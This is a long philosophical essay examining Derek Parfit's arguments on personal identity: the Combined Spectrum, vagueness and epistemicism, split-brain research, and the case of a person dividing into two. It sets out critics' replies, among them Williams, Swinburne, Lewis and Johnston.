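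Someone who thinks that a Replica would be a different person, and that there is always an answer to whether the resulting person is the original, has to believe in a critical percentage of replaced cells. The same problem arises if identity depends on some crucial part of the brain, because surgeons could replace 10 or 60 per cent of that part. An experiment could not reveal the percentage, because however many of a volunteer's cells the surgeons replaced, the person who woke up would be exactly like the volunteer and would believe that he was the volunteer.

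Again the patient can say that he would survive in every case, and Parfit thought that most people would find this the least implausible of the three views. It implies that the Replica is the patient, so psychological continuity is enough for survival even without the original brain. Together the two spectra suggest a hybrid view, on which either physical or psychological continuity is enough. This view is coherent, but Parfit thought it open to grave objections, and he found one by combining the two arguments.

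### Turning into Greta Garbo

In the **Combined Spectrum**, surgeons replace the patient's cells with cells like those of the film actress Greta Garbo at thirty, rather than with duplicates of his own. Parfit supposed that scientists had recorded the states of all her cells at that age. In the mildest operations, the surgeons replace only a few cells. The patient wakes with eyes a little more like Garbo's, a few apparent memories of her life and a new enjoyment of acting. In later cases, he has fewer of his old cells and more of Garbo's features. Near the far end, the person who wakes is just like Garbo except for a few of the patient's cells, a few of his habits and a few apparent memories that fit his past. At the end, the scientists destroy the patient's brain and body and make a Replica of Garbo out of new matter.

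| Spectrum | Brain at the far end | Psychology at the far end | Can the patient plausibly survive throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | The patient's own | Like Napoleon's | Yes, if the same brain is enough |
| Physical | New | Like the patient's | Yes, if psychological continuity is enough |
| Combined | New | Like Garbo's | No |

The person at the far end of the spectrum has no connection with the patient, and Parfit thought nothing could be clearer than that she is not him. So we can't say that the patient survives in every case. Either there is a sharp border between survival and death that we can't detect, or in some cases the question of whether he survives has no answer.

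Parfit gave two reasons for rejecting the hidden border. First, it would make the difference between life and death consist in something trivial. The patient would definitely survive one operation but definitely die in the next, which replaced only a few more cells and produced one more small change of memory or character. Yet most people who insist on an answer do so because they think the difference between being alive and being dead is deep. Second, no evidence could locate the border. Even the first case in which the person who wakes denies being the patient would not show that the patient had died, since people can be wrong about who they are. Parfit found each of these claims hard to believe, and thought that together they were less plausible than reductionism. He concluded that in the central cases it is an empty question whether the patient survives.

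This conclusion weakens the reasoning behind the first two spectra. If small steps were enough to show that someone survives at the far end, they would also show that Garbo's Replica is the patient. But the Combined Spectrum doesn't show that Williams was wrong about the prisoner. Someone who accepts the Physical Criterion can still say that the prisoner survives every psychological change because his brain continues, and that questions about survival can lack an answer only once surgeons start to replace the brain. Someone who accepts the Psychological Criterion can place the unanswerable cases elsewhere. Parfit's argument is compatible with both views, provided that they allow that some cases have no answer.

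### How could there be no answer?

In his 1995 essay, Parfit separated two claims about the question "Would that person be me?" in these cases. One is that the question is *indeterminate*, meaning that neither "yes" nor "no" would be true. The other is that it is *empty*, meaning that we could know the full truth about what will happen without answering it. An empty question can still have an answer. Suppose I know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learn that this makes them a copse. I now know that there is a copse on the hill, but I have learned only about the word "copse", not about the hill. Parfit thought that all questions about personal identity are empty in this way once we know the facts about physical and psychological continuity. Our concept of a person usually settles the answer, but it doesn't in the middle of a spectrum.

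Parfit contrasted this with a question he could not regard as merely verbal. Suppose we know everything about the behaviour and nervous system of an insect or an extraterrestrial. It wriggles, apparently because of an injury, and we ask whether it is in great pain or is no more conscious than a machine. Parfit found it incredible that these two answers could describe the same state of affairs.

His critics have tried to extend this thought to identity. Pomona College's *The Combined Spectrum* (2023), a set of notes for philosophy students, gives an argument taken from Williams. Suppose it is indeterminate whether I am Q, who is looking at a white room. Then it is indeterminate whether I see the white room. But that can't be indeterminate, so it can't be indeterminate whether I am Q.

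A reductionist can reply that Q definitely sees the room, and sees it as vividly as anyone sees anything. It is indeterminate whether the patient, speaking before the operation, could truly have called Q "me". When we try to imagine the case, we picture the room from Q's point of view and then ask whether we are there, but that point of view exists whether or not we describe Q as the patient. This reply seems to me correct, though it is harder to keep in mind than the corresponding reply about clubs, since there is nothing it is like to be a club.

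The oddness of the claim has also encouraged a misreading. The philosopher Richard Swinburne took reductionists to mean that in the middle cases a later person's pain would be partly mine. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) denied meaning this and agreed with Swinburne that it makes no sense. In his view, the physical and psychological connections hold to a reduced degree, but it doesn't follow that the pain belongs partly to several people.

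### What would have counted against Parfit?

The argument from the Combined Spectrum rests on the factual assumption that our psychological features depend on the states of our brains. If so, replacing more of the patient's cells with Garbo's would change him by degrees. If something else carried his memories and character, the results might have been quite different. In the case Parfit described, surgeons could replace much of a brain, even with dissimilar cells, and the person who woke would still be exactly like the patient. Then, at some critical percentage, all of the patient's psychology would disappear at once. We could discover this sharp border, and we would naturally say that something had either stopped existing or stopped interacting with the brain.

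Parfit imagined a Japanese woman who remembers a Bronze Age life to show what might persuade us that such a carrier exists. Her case would not show that the carrier must exist either completely or not at all. He suggested that doctors would need to have found a pattern in brain damage and mental illness to support that further claim. Some injuries would leave the person fundamentally unaltered, others would produce a completely new person with no psychological continuity with the old one, and nobody would ever find or produce a case in between. In fact, people can lose some memories and keep others, and their characters can change in part. These familiar facts support Parfit's assumption better than his science fiction does.

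Believers in souls can avoid this test by claiming that the soul is independent of memory and character, as in the series of souls that Locke and Kant described. On this view, which Parfit called the Featureless Cartesian View, a new Ego might take over your body while you read this page, with your memories and character unchanged. We could not call this unlikely, because there would never be any evidence about how often it happens. Parfit had more sympathy with the charge that this version is unintelligible.

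### Can a small change have a large effect?

Swinburne believes in souls and accepts the sharp border. In *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?*, an extract from his book published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he suggests that Parfit finds a border hard to believe because he supposes that a small difference in a cause can make only a small difference in its effect. Science has shown that small differences can have large effects. The flap of a butterfly's wing can set off a hurricane elsewhere a few days later. In the brain, a tiny change in the amount of neurotransmitter released at a synapse can determine whether a neuron fires, which may cause many others to fire. So replacing one more neuron might determine who wakes up.

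But a hurricane is a large effect that we can describe without mentioning the butterfly. In the Combined Spectrum, the two people who would wake on either side of the supposed border are almost exactly alike in body and mind. Any other large difference between them must have no effect on what either remembers, thinks or does. A soul could provide such a difference, so the comparison with chaos helps someone who already believes in souls to explain how a border could arise, but it gives nobody else a reason to expect one. Parfit also did not rely on a general rule about causes. He held that if there is no soul, a person's survival *consists in* such facts as which cells remain, so there is no separate effect for the last few cells to bring about.

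The spectrum is less effective against Swinburne himself. He argues for the soul on other grounds, starting from Descartes's thought that I can conceive of existing without a body, and he holds that being the same person is having the same soul. Someone who accepts this need not agree that the patient couldn't survive in every case in the Combined Spectrum, since nothing in the story rules out that the patient's soul will be joined to Garbo's Replica. Parfit could say only that we have no reason to believe this, and the dispute would then depend on Descartes's argument and the evidence about brains.

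*No Work for a Theory of Personal Identity*, a response to Swinburne, raises a different doubt, arguing that we have little reason to believe surgeons could replace any and every part of a brain in the way Swinburne imagines. This doubt also applies to Parfit's spectra. Parfit thought most of these operations would always be impossible, but only technically. His argument requires the conditional claim that if someone did carry them out, the results would vary by degrees. Evidence from brain damage gives this claim some support, though no injury comes close to turning one person into another.

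### Is this only the paradox of the heap?

Anyone who has met the ancient paradox of the heap will recognize the pattern. Number the operations in the Combined Spectrum from 0 to 1,000, where 0 is no operation at all and 1,000 produces Garbo's Replica. The paradoxical argument runs:

1. In case 0, the person who wakes is the patient.
2. For every *n*, if the person who wakes in case *n* is the patient, so is the person who wakes in case *n* + 1.
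3. Therefore, in case 1,000, the person who wakes is the patient.

If we start with a heap of sand and take away one grain at a time, the same reasoning would show that a single grain is a heap. That conclusion is absurd, so perhaps we should not trust the reasoning when it is applied to people.

Parfit himself raised this objection against the argument that the person survives throughout the Psychological Spectrum. It does not undermine his use of the Combined Spectrum, because there he agreed that the conclusion is false and asked where the reasoning goes wrong. The vagueness of "heap" troubles nobody, and if we needed to, we could decide to call ten grains a heap and nine grains not a heap. Most people would not accept such a decision about whether they will be alive tomorrow. They think that their own existence is unlike a heap's, so they owe an explanation of the difference. They cannot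 provide one by replying that the spectrum is just another case of the paradox of the heap, because that reply treats the two as alike.

Still, the comparison leaves Parfit with a problem. In classical logic, if statement 2 is false, there is some *n* for which the patient wakes in case *n* but not in case *n* + 1, which is the border that Parfit found incredible. To avoid it, he needs an account of vagueness that lets us reject statement 2 without accepting a border. He never gave one, saying only that he did not need to solve the paradox. *Death by Redescription* (2022) finds a conspicuous gap here. Philosophers usually trace the indeterminacy in such puzzles to vagueness, but Parfit avoided that topic and appealed instead to empty questions, without explaining how emptiness and vagueness are related. This matters because, as the example of the copse shows, a question can be empty and still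 have an answer.

Brueckner (1993), in *Parfit on what matters in survival*, raised a related difficulty, which Parfit (1993) reports in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*. If the patient determinately survives the early operations, and it is indeterminate whether he survives the middle ones, there must be a last case in which he determinately survives and a last indeterminate case, after which he is determinately dead. Parfit, who objected to one sharp line, is then committed to two. Swinburne makes the same complaint with numbers. He asks why the question should have no answer when someone keeps between 45 and 55 per cent of their brain, rather than between 40 and 60.

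Parfit admitted that he didn't know how to deal with borderline cases of borderline cases, but he was sure the problem could not show that there are no borderline cases. That is reasonable, because the same difficulty arises for "heap", "bald" and "red", and few people conclude from it that a single hair separates the bald from the rest, though some philosophers do.

### What if every vague word has a sharp border?

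According to epistemicism, vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, holds that vague language requires no departure from classical logic or from *bivalence*, the principle that every statement is either true or false. In a borderline case, we cannot know whether the statement is true or false. On this view, there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, but nobody can find out what it is.

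One argument for epistemicism applies directly to Parfit. Wright (1995), a critic of epistemicism, sets out its starting point in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*: for any meaningful statement P, "P" is true if and only if P. Suppose someone says of a middle case that neither "She is the patient" nor "She is not the patient" is true. If "She is the patient" is not true, then she is not the patient. If "She is not the patient" is not true, then it is not the case that she is not the patient. These conclusions contradict each other. Parfit often said that in the middle cases it would be "neither true nor false" that a future person is me, so he seems to face this contradiction. He could avoid it by saying that neither statement is *determinately* true, as he sometimes did in 1993, but he would then have to explain what "determinately" adds. Wright regards the defences of epistemicism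 as tours de force, but thinks that philosophers should dismiss them and keep looking for a coherent account of indeterminacy.

If epistemicism is correct, one of Parfit's main claims is false. In 1999 Parfit still held that our identity could be determinate in every conceivable case only if our existence involved some simple substance, such as a Cartesian Ego. Epistemicists think every case has an answer, for heaps and nations as well as persons, and that this requires no such substance. Parfit had asked what, if there is no soul, could make it true that the patient wakes up in one case and not in the next. Epistemicists answer that how we use the words "same person" fixes the border, in ways too complicated for anyone to trace.

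A sharp border would give little comfort to those who feel that their survival must be a deep fact. It would lie where it does because of how people speak, and the events on either side would still differ by only a few cells. Parfit allowed for something similar in his 1995 essay, where he wrote that if we knew all the facts about the continuities but not the answer to a question about identity, we would be ignorant only about our language. So an epistemicist can be a reductionist who thinks that the question "Am I about to die?" is empty even though it always has an answer. This suggests that Parfit put too much weight on indeterminacy. The Combined Spectrum supports the claim that any border between life and death would be as shallow as the border of a heap, which would be enough to surprise most people.

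Epistemicists disagree about whether their view commits them to sharp borders. Williamson and Roy Sorensen think it does and consider this a drawback, while Watson argues in *Vagueness* that it does not.

### Does it follow that identity is not what matters?

Parfit used the spectrum to argue about what identity is, and also about what matters. Gustafsson states the second argument clearly. You stand in the relation that matters to the person who wakes at the near end of the spectrum, but not to the person who wakes at the far end. At some points in the middle, you seem to stand in this relation only to a limited degree. Identity does not have degrees, because one thing cannot be 40 per cent identical with another. Therefore identity is not the relation that matters.

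As early as 1971, Parfit wrote that personal identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic and is by nature a matter of degree. This idea depends on the Combined or Psychological Spectrum, because in the Physical Spectrum the person who wakes is always fully psychologically continuous with the patient. On Parfit's view, which allows any cause of that continuity, what matters therefore holds to the same degree throughout the Physical Spectrum.

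The argument from degrees needs separate support for the claim that concern should come in degrees, which does not follow from the claim that identity can be indeterminate. Someone could accept that there is no answer in the middle cases and still think that identity is what matters. They would say that where it is indeterminate whether I survive, it is also indeterminate whether I have reason for special concern.

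Parfit discussed the proposal that we should simply draw a line, for example by stipulating that a patient survives if he keeps at least half his cells. He argued that it would be irrational to regard an operation just on the near side of this line as being as good as ordinary survival and one just beyond it as being as bad as death, since the two barely differ. We chose the line arbitrarily, so it can't justify a difference in attitude. Suppose full concern is 1 and no special concern is 0. If concern starts at 1, ends at 0, and changes by no more than 0.01 between neighbouring cases, then in some case it must lie between 0.49 and 0.51. A relation that is simply present or absent could not justify concern of that strength.

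This argument is better than an appeal to our intuitions about the middle cases. It also works against an epistemicist, who believes in a sharp but unknowable line, because that line would fall between two neighbouring cases as similar as any other pair. But the argument assumes that each case calls for a definite amount of concern, and a defender of identity can reply that the amount is itself indeterminate. If the patient has to decide how much to pay to spare the person who wakes an hour of pain, he may sensibly choose a middling sum. Someone who thinks that reasons for concern come in degrees would say that he has half the usual reason to care, while the defender of identity can say that he is compromising because nothing settles whether the pain will be his.

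Gustafsson mentions another way to defend the importance of identity, due to David Lewis. On this view, a person is made up of successive stages, and being a person comes in degrees. The relation of being stages of the same person then also comes in degrees, so it can vary along with what matters. This defence gives up the idea that identity is all-or-nothing, which was much of what people wanted to save.

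Brueckner suspected that Parfit's reasoning about indeterminacy undermined itself. As Parfit reports the objection, he seemed to argue for indeterminacy by assuming that identity is what matters, then use the indeterminacy to show that identity is not what matters, and then conclude from this that there is no indeterminacy after all. Brueckner suggested that Parfit could instead argue that if identity were what matters, it would be indeterminate, and that if it were indeterminate, it would not be what matters, so it cannot be what matters. Parfit answered that he had never given up indeterminacy and that his argument did not require it. He reasoned that identity cannot be what matters if a relation can contain everything that matters while the question of whether it amounts to identity is empty.

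That answer is convincing where we already agree that the relation contains everything that matters. Parfit was writing about the case of a person who divides, where he thought we should agree. We can't assume this in the middle of the Combined Spectrum, because the patient has lost part of both his brain and his psychology. The argument from degrees also couldn't show that Relation R is what matters. Brueckner made a similar point about his suggested repair, and Parfit agreed that the claim about Relation R needs its own defence. Physical and psychological connections weaken together in the Combined Spectrum, so if we care less about the person near the far end, we can't tell which loss is responsible.

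Williams's prisoner is also a problem for the argument from degrees. As the surgeon describes each switch, the prisoner's fear stays the same, although each switch would remove more of his psychological connections with the person who will suffer. Parfit would say that the prisoner is afraid because he believes in a further fact that will be wholly present until the pain stops, and that there is no such fact. But the argument from degrees is supposed to start from judgments we already make about concern, and many people make the opposite judgment here. Parfit's argument from division supports his conclusion better, because in division the connections hold at full strength and identity still seems to fail.

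## If one person divides into two, is anything that matters lost?

Parfit approached the case of division through a kind of brain surgery that people have actually had.

### Split brains

A bundle of fibres called the corpus callosum joins the two upper hemispheres of the human brain. Surgeons occasionally cut it in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading from one side to the other. Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and receives input from the opposite half of the visual field, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. In these patients, psychologists can therefore put a separate question to each hemisphere and get two answers.

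In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit simplified the findings into one imaginary test. A patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. Each half displays a question about how many colours he can see, and he writes "Only one" with both hands. When the question changes to which colour he sees, he writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other.

The real cases were messier. One patient held a pipe out of sight in his left hand and tried to write its name with that hand. He slowly wrote P and I, then quickly finished the word as PENCIL, apparently because the left hemisphere had guessed from the first two letters. The right hemisphere then regained control, crossed out the wrong letters and drew a pipe. Another patient complained that when he embraced his wife, his left hand sometimes pushed her away. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry described the result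 of the surgery as "two separate spheres of consciousness", and Parfit accepted this as a fact.

### The Physics Exam

Parfit then imagines that his own hemispheres are equally able, and that he can disconnect and reconnect them by moving his eyebrows. With fifteen minutes left in a physics exam, he sees two ways of tackling the last question. He divides his mind for ten minutes, does one calculation with each hand, and reunites his mind to write out the better result.

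In each stream of consciousness, he loses half his visual field and all feeling in one arm, but his experience is otherwise unchanged. He can see his other hand writing, but he is no more aware of the thoughts behind it than of another candidate's thoughts. When he reunites his mind, he suddenly seems to remember doing each calculation without being aware of the other.

The idea that more than one person took this exam is hard to believe. If the division created two new people, each lived for ten minutes and wrongly believed he was Parfit. If Parfit did one calculation and somebody else did the other, he later remembers doing both but is wrong about one, without being able to tell which one.

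But if only one person took the exam, a common account of the unity of consciousness is wrong. On this account, the experiences someone is having at a given moment are united because they all belong to the same person. During those ten minutes, Parfit is having the experiences in both streams, but they are not all united. In one stream, he feels writer's cramp and hears his neighbour's pen squeaking, without being aware of what he is thinking in the other. To keep the account, we would have to say that each stream belongs to a subject of experiences that is not a person, and it is hard to say what such a subject could be.

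Parfit proposed instead that experiences are united when there is a single state of awareness of them all, as when someone hears a bell strike and sees ravens fly past the bell-tower. He conceded that in one sense this only redescribes the unity, but he thought no deep explanation was needed.

### What recent research says

The evidence for two streams is less secure than it seemed in 1984. In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues reported tests on two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. As the traditional account predicts, the patients could not compare things shown in opposite halves of the visual field. But they were aware of things in either half, and could respond to them in speech or with either hand.

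Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) suspected the hemispheres were sending each other signals, a process called cross-cueing. For example, a tiny eye movement might indicate to the speaking hemisphere where something had appeared, though not what it was. They noted that one of the patients had shown this pattern. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, replied that such signals carry very little information, probably too little for most of the tasks. They also thought patients had no reason to develop the habit, because ordinary eye movements already give both hemispheres information about the world.

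The same paper describes a patient, DDC, who had to say whether two shapes were the same. When the shapes were in opposite halves of his visual field, his answers were no better than guesses, yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of trials. When both were in the same half, he did better than chance but was highly confident on only 21 per cent. In a second experiment, he saw a shape and then a symbol indicating how to respond, and he could combine the two even when they appeared on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the operation had split his automatic visual processing but not his slower, deliberate thought.

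*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports the traditional pattern again in three new patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. One woman located touches on her fingers correctly in all 26 trials when she answered with the same hand, but in only 4 of 30 when she used the other. Many of the other tests had only a handful of trials. A fourth patient, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of the fibres intact, showed no sign of disconnection six years later. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) adds that his brain activity looked fully synchronized.

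These experiments measure how information passes between the hemispheres, which does not settle how many streams of consciousness there are. Two streams might coordinate their behaviour, and a single stream might contain experiences that do not fit together, like a film whose sound is out of step with its pictures. In *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers from both sides of the dispute, De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to decide the question. They also took seriously the idea that two conscious agents might share some experiences and not others.

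Parfit was therefore too confident that consciousness had already divided in real patients. This weakens one of his replies to believers in Cartesian Egos. They could claim that if surgeons separated the hemispheres, at most one resulting stream of consciousness would be continuous with the original, and he replied that actual cases had refuted this claim. The Physics Exam is less affected, because it only requires that division be possible. The argument from complete division depends even less on these patients, because it puts the hemispheres in different heads, where no remaining fibres or eye movements could connect them.

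### Two halves, two bodies

Parfit built up to complete division in small steps. Suppose a man's body is dying, and his identical twin has a healthy body but a dying brain. If surgeons put the man's brain into his twin's body, it seems that he survives, because receiving a whole new body is the limiting case of receiving a new heart or new lungs. People have also survived strokes and injuries that disabled one hemisphere. So it seems that the man would survive if surgeons successfully transplanted one hemisphere and destroyed the other. In his 1995 essay, Parfit called this the Single Case.

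In the Double Case, which Parfit also called My Division, the patient is one of three identical triplets. An accident has fatally injured his body and the brains of his brothers, Jack and Bill. Surgeons put one half of his brain into Jack's body and the other into Bill's. Two people wake up, and we can again call them Lefty and Righty. Each believes that he is the patient, seems to remember the patient's life and has the patient's character. Parfit took the case from David Wiggins, and wrote that he had decided to study philosophy "almost entirely" because the case enthralled him.

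Parfit admitted that the operation would probably always be impossible, because surgeons would have to divide the lower brain as well as the hemispheres without impairing its function. He considered this a merely technical obstacle.

There seem to be four possibilities: the patient survives as neither man, as Lefty, as Righty, or as both.

If he survives as neither, he has ceased to exist. But he would have survived if just one transplant had succeeded, and it is hard to see how the success of the other could end his existence.

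If the patient survives only as Lefty or only as Righty, something must make him that man instead of the other. But the two halves of his brain are exactly alike, and so, at first, are the two men. A believer in Cartesian Egos can say that the patient's Ego wakes up in one of the bodies at random, but nobody could find out which. Even if Lefty were the survivor, he couldn't trust his belief that he was, because he would know that Righty believed the same about himself on the same grounds.

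If the patient is identical with both Lefty and Righty, they must be identical with each other, and they appear to be two people. Parfit considered several ways around this:

- Perhaps Lefty and Righty are really one person with two bodies and a divided mind. But suppose they live at opposite ends of the Earth, change over many years, and one day play tennis without recognizing each other. We would have to say that the man on each side of the net is playing against himself.
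- Perhaps they are two people who together make up a third, the patient, as the Pope's three crowns together make one crown. If they then fight a duel, there are three people fighting, one on each side and one on both. If one of them dies, it is unclear whether this is a murder, a suicide or both.
- Perhaps each of them was the patient before the operation, and neither is the patient now. But then whatever happened to the patient happened to each of them. If he did not survive, neither did they, so the two men now walking around must be new, and the story involves five people.

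Parfit concluded that the question is empty, like the question of whether the French Socialist Party survived its split in 1881. Once we know that there will be two people, each with half the patient's brain and fully psychologically continuous with him, we know what happens to him. Parfit did think the best description is that the patient is neither of them. This seems as bad as death only if identity is what matters. If it isn't, the double success need not be a failure.

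*Parfit on Division* objects that Parfit left out some answers. A reductionist could say that it is indeterminate whether the patient is Lefty or Righty. He can't logically be both, but it doesn't follow that he is neither, and the essay recommends leaving the question open until someone gives a good reason to settle it. This seems fair as a point about how we use the words "same person".

### The argument

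We can set out Parfit's argument like this:

1. In the Single Case, the patient's relation to the man who wakes up contains what matters in survival.
2. In the Double Case, the patient's relation to Lefty is intrinsically the same as that relation, and so is his relation to Righty.
3. If two relations are intrinsically the same, and one contains what matters, so does the other.
4. Therefore, in the Double Case, the patient's relation to each man contains what matters.
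5. The patient is not identical with Lefty or with Righty.
6. Therefore, a relation can contain what matters without being identity, and identity is not what matters.

The intrinsic features of a relation between two people concern only those two people and what connects them, such as brain tissue and memories, and not what happens to anybody else. The argument relies heavily on premise 3, though Parfit often did not emphasize it.

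The argument doesn't assume that Relation R is what matters. Lewis took Parfit to assume this, and Brueckner objected that Parfit was not entitled to. Parfit (1993) replied that he had not mentioned psychological continuity at that point. He had claimed only that identity is a one-one relation, which can't hold between one person and two others, and that what matters need not be one-one.

Parfit compared someone who regards division as death to someone who refuses a drug that would double their remaining years because they think taking it would kill them. The only difference in division is that the extra years run at the same time. He thought that treating division as death confused having two future lives with having none.

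Parfit allowed that division might be somewhat worse than ordinary survival. Both resulting people would want to write the book the patient was planning, but it would be pointless for both to write it. The woman who loved the patient could not give each of them her undivided attention. But division could also be better. If the patient had wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, each man could take up one career and be proud of the other's success. Division would help less if the patient were torn between an unpleasant duty and a seductive desire, because the man who took on the duty would also feel the desire.

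In the 1995 essay, Parfit added an analogy with an imaginary community where every couple has exactly two children, who are always twins. A child who loses its twin suffers psychological damage from growing up alone, and people there believe it matters greatly for each child to have a twin. Then some couples start having triplets. None of these children has a twin, but only because each has two siblings, and none will suffer the damage. The parents should realize that what mattered was having at least one sibling. Parfit thought we should make a similar correction and care about there being at least one future person related to us in the right way.

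### Williams's two requirements

Bernard Williams had drawn a different lesson from the possibility of duplication. He thought that a criterion of personal identity must meet two requirements:

- Only the intrinsic features of my relation to a future person can settle whether that person is me. What happens to anybody else must make no difference.
- Since personal identity has great significance, whether it holds cannot depend on a trivial fact.

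The Psychological Criterion, with its rule against branching, meets neither. In Simple Teletransportation, the Wide version of the criterion implies that the Replica on Mars is the traveller. Suppose scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, later use the same blueprint to make a second Replica. The criterion then implies that when the second Replica wakes up, the traveller ceases to exist and a new person takes over his body on Mars, though nobody around him notices any change. Williams concluded that even a single Replica would not be the traveller, because the traveller's relation to it is the same whether or not anyone makes another.

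Appealing to the brain does not avoid the difficulty. Suppose that one half of the patient's brain is already in Jack's body when a surgeon in another wing of the hospital drops and destroys the other half. According to the Physical Criterion, the patient wakes up in Jack's body, but would have woken up in neither body if the second transplant had also succeeded.

Parfit argued that no plausible criterion of identity can meet both of Williams's requirements, but that his own account of what matters can meet revised versions of them. Whether the patient's relation to Lefty contains what matters depends only on that relation, and the success of the other transplant makes little difference at most. Relation R can't fail to hold because of a trivial fact, since there must be a deep difference between someone being psychologically continuous with the patient and nobody being so. On this view,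 Williams was right that something so important should not depend on a surgeon's grip in another room, but he should have applied this demand to what matters instead of to identity.

### Did two people share the body all along?

David Lewis tried to defend the view that identity and Relation R both matter. He thought a person is a series of stages, so two people can share stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this proposal, Lefty and Righty shared the patient's body from the start and had all their stages before the operation in common. So the operation doesn't turn one person into two, and each of them survives it as himself.

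Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, restates the objection Parfit made in his 1976 reply. Suppose that Lefty dies soon after the operation and Righty lives for another forty years. Before the operation they share a single stage, which is R-related to all of Righty's later stages. So if Relation R is what matters, Lefty already has what matters in Righty's long life. If identity is what matters, he does not, because he is not Righty. The two answers therefore differ even when we count people as Lewis does.

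Lewis answered that before the operation the two men share every thought, so neither can have a wish about himself alone. They can wish that at least one of them will survive, and Righty's survival fulfils this wish. But this is not what people ordinarily want when they want to go on living. Parfit had complained that Lewis had to misdescribe that desire to make his reconciliation work, and the complaint seems justified. Lewis's proposal also makes the number of people in the hospital bed depend on what happens later, so that if the surgeon drops half of the brain, there was only ever one patient.

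### Does a strange case change what matters in ordinary ones?

Mark Johnston also holds that identity can matter even if the facts in which it consists do not matter in themselves. He accepted that it would be reasonable for the patient to care about Lefty and Righty, but denied that this shows much about the rest of us. He argued that division is a strange case for which our ordinary concern did not prepare us, and that the sensible response is to extend our concern to the people who result. Our concern for our own futures could still be based on identity in normal cases.

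*Parfit on Division* supports this with an example. Gunther looks after a geranium that his mother left him and has no interest in other plants. If the geranium divided into two equally good successors, he would not regard this as a disaster. He might keep caring for both, even after botanists decided that neither was the original. Yet he still cares specifically about his mother's geranium. He cares about the successors because, as he now uses the words, it is unclear whether either is that plant.

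A defender of Parfit can ask why the patient should extend his concern to these two people rather than to two strangers. The natural answer is that he is related to each of them exactly as he would be to his future self in the Single Case. That relation then seems to be what justifies his concern, and it is present in ordinary survival too. Johnston could reply that the relation justifies concern in division only because it so closely resembles survival, which is what the patient cared about all along.

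The division case alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Parfit's analogy with triplets persuades us because we know why having a twin mattered, which was that children suffer when they grow up alone. If we had an equally clear account of why survival matters, we could check whether division preserves what makes it matter. Without one, we can still accept Johnston's more cautious conclusion, though even that implies that someone can have good reason for this kind of concern about a person who isn't them.

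Ernest Sosa also defended the importance of surviving. Someone defending a view like his could say that division is a real loss, but that much is gained in return. A father might gladly give his life to save his two children while still thinking that his own survival matters. Likewise, the patient could regret that he will cease to exist but be consoled that two people will carry on with his plans. So the fact that division is much better than ordinary death does not show that it contains everything that matters in survival.

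This is a good objection to anyone who compares division only with death, but Parfit compares it with the Single Case. If surviving matters greatly in itself, the patient has a strong reason to prefer that the second transplant fail, and he should be willing to pay the surgeon to drop the other half of his brain. Most people would find this bizarre, since it would improve nothing in the life of the man who wakes up in Jack's body, except that he would have no double. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* make the similar point that it would not be rational to try to bring about uniqueness for its own sake.

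### Must what matters be intrinsic?

We can also reject premise 3. Many things matter to us partly because of facts outside them. A woman who discovers that her husband has a second family may find that her marriage has lost most of its value to her, even if he has always treated her the same way. Someone might feel similarly about having a double. *Parfit on Division* suggests that uniqueness may itself be valuable. A critic can add that Parfit let identity depend on what happens to other people, so he needs to explain why what matters can't also depend on that.

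Parfit could give up the strict version of the premise. His own remarks about the unfinished book and the divided attention of the woman he loves show that a second person can make division worse. He needs only the weaker claim that the existence of a second person can't remove most of what matters. The husband's second family does so much damage because it shows that he has broken his promises and deceived his wife for years. It is hard to find anything comparable in division, particularly if Lefty and Righty live on different continents and never meet. Someone could still insist that uniqueness itself determines whether a future is worth caring about in this special way. This position is consistent, but it implies that a great deal depends on whether a surgeon in another wing makes a mistake.

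### Half a brain each

If the argument succeeds, it shows that something other than identity can give the patient what matters, but not what that something is. It could be psychological continuity or having enough of the same brain, since Lefty and Righty are both fully psychologically continuous with the patient and each has half of his brain. Parfit acknowledged both possibilities in 1995, when he wrote that what matters is having at least one future person who is psychologically continuous with him "and/or who has enough of my brain".

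*Parfit on Division* considers what is left of different criteria of identity once we remove the rule against branching. A purely psychological criterion leaves us with psychological continuity, and one that requires a continuing brain leaves us with having enough of the same brain. So someone who accepts the Physical Criterion could agree with every step of the argument from division, look forward to waking up as both Lefty and Righty, and still refuse to enter the teletransporter.

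## Can identity matter if the facts it consists in do not?

Parfit also argued against the importance of identity without asking anyone to imagine dividing. In his 1995 essay, Parfit reasoned directly from reductionism:

1. A person's identity over time just consists in other facts.
2. When a fact just consists in other facts, they alone can be rationally or morally important.
3. Therefore, personal identity cannot be rationally or morally important. Only the facts in which it consists can be.

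Mark Johnston, who rejects this reasoning, named it the Argument from Below, because it starts from the importance of the lower-level facts. If it works, it applies to an ordinary night's sleep as much as to brain surgery. It doesn't show which lower-level facts matter, or that any do. Parfit had to argue separately that Relation R matters, and someone who thinks keeping the same brain matters in itself can accept all three steps.

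### Three kinds of reductionism

To explain what "just consists in" means, Parfit distinguished three views that a reductionist could hold about persons:

- *Identifying Reductionism*: a person just is a body.
- *Constitutive Reductionism*: a person is distinct from their body and experiences, but the person's existence just consists in theirs.
- *Eliminative Reductionism*: there are brains, bodies, thoughts and experiences, but no persons.

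Parfit held the constitutive view and thought that people sometimes overlook it. Someone might first claim that a nation just is a group of people on some territory. If arguments then persuade them that a nation must be distinct from both the group and the territory, they may conclude that there are no nations.

Premise 2 is easy to accept on the identifying and eliminative views. If a patient just is his body, then his survival and his body's survival are one fact, which can't be more important than itself. If there are no persons, there is no personal identity to be important. But on the constitutive view a person and a body are two things, like a statue and its bronze, and it is less obvious that one can't matter more than the other. A collector might pay a million pounds for a bronze statue and only a few hundred for the same weight of metal. If a thief melts the statue down, the collector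 may get all the bronze back and still lose nearly all of the statue's value.

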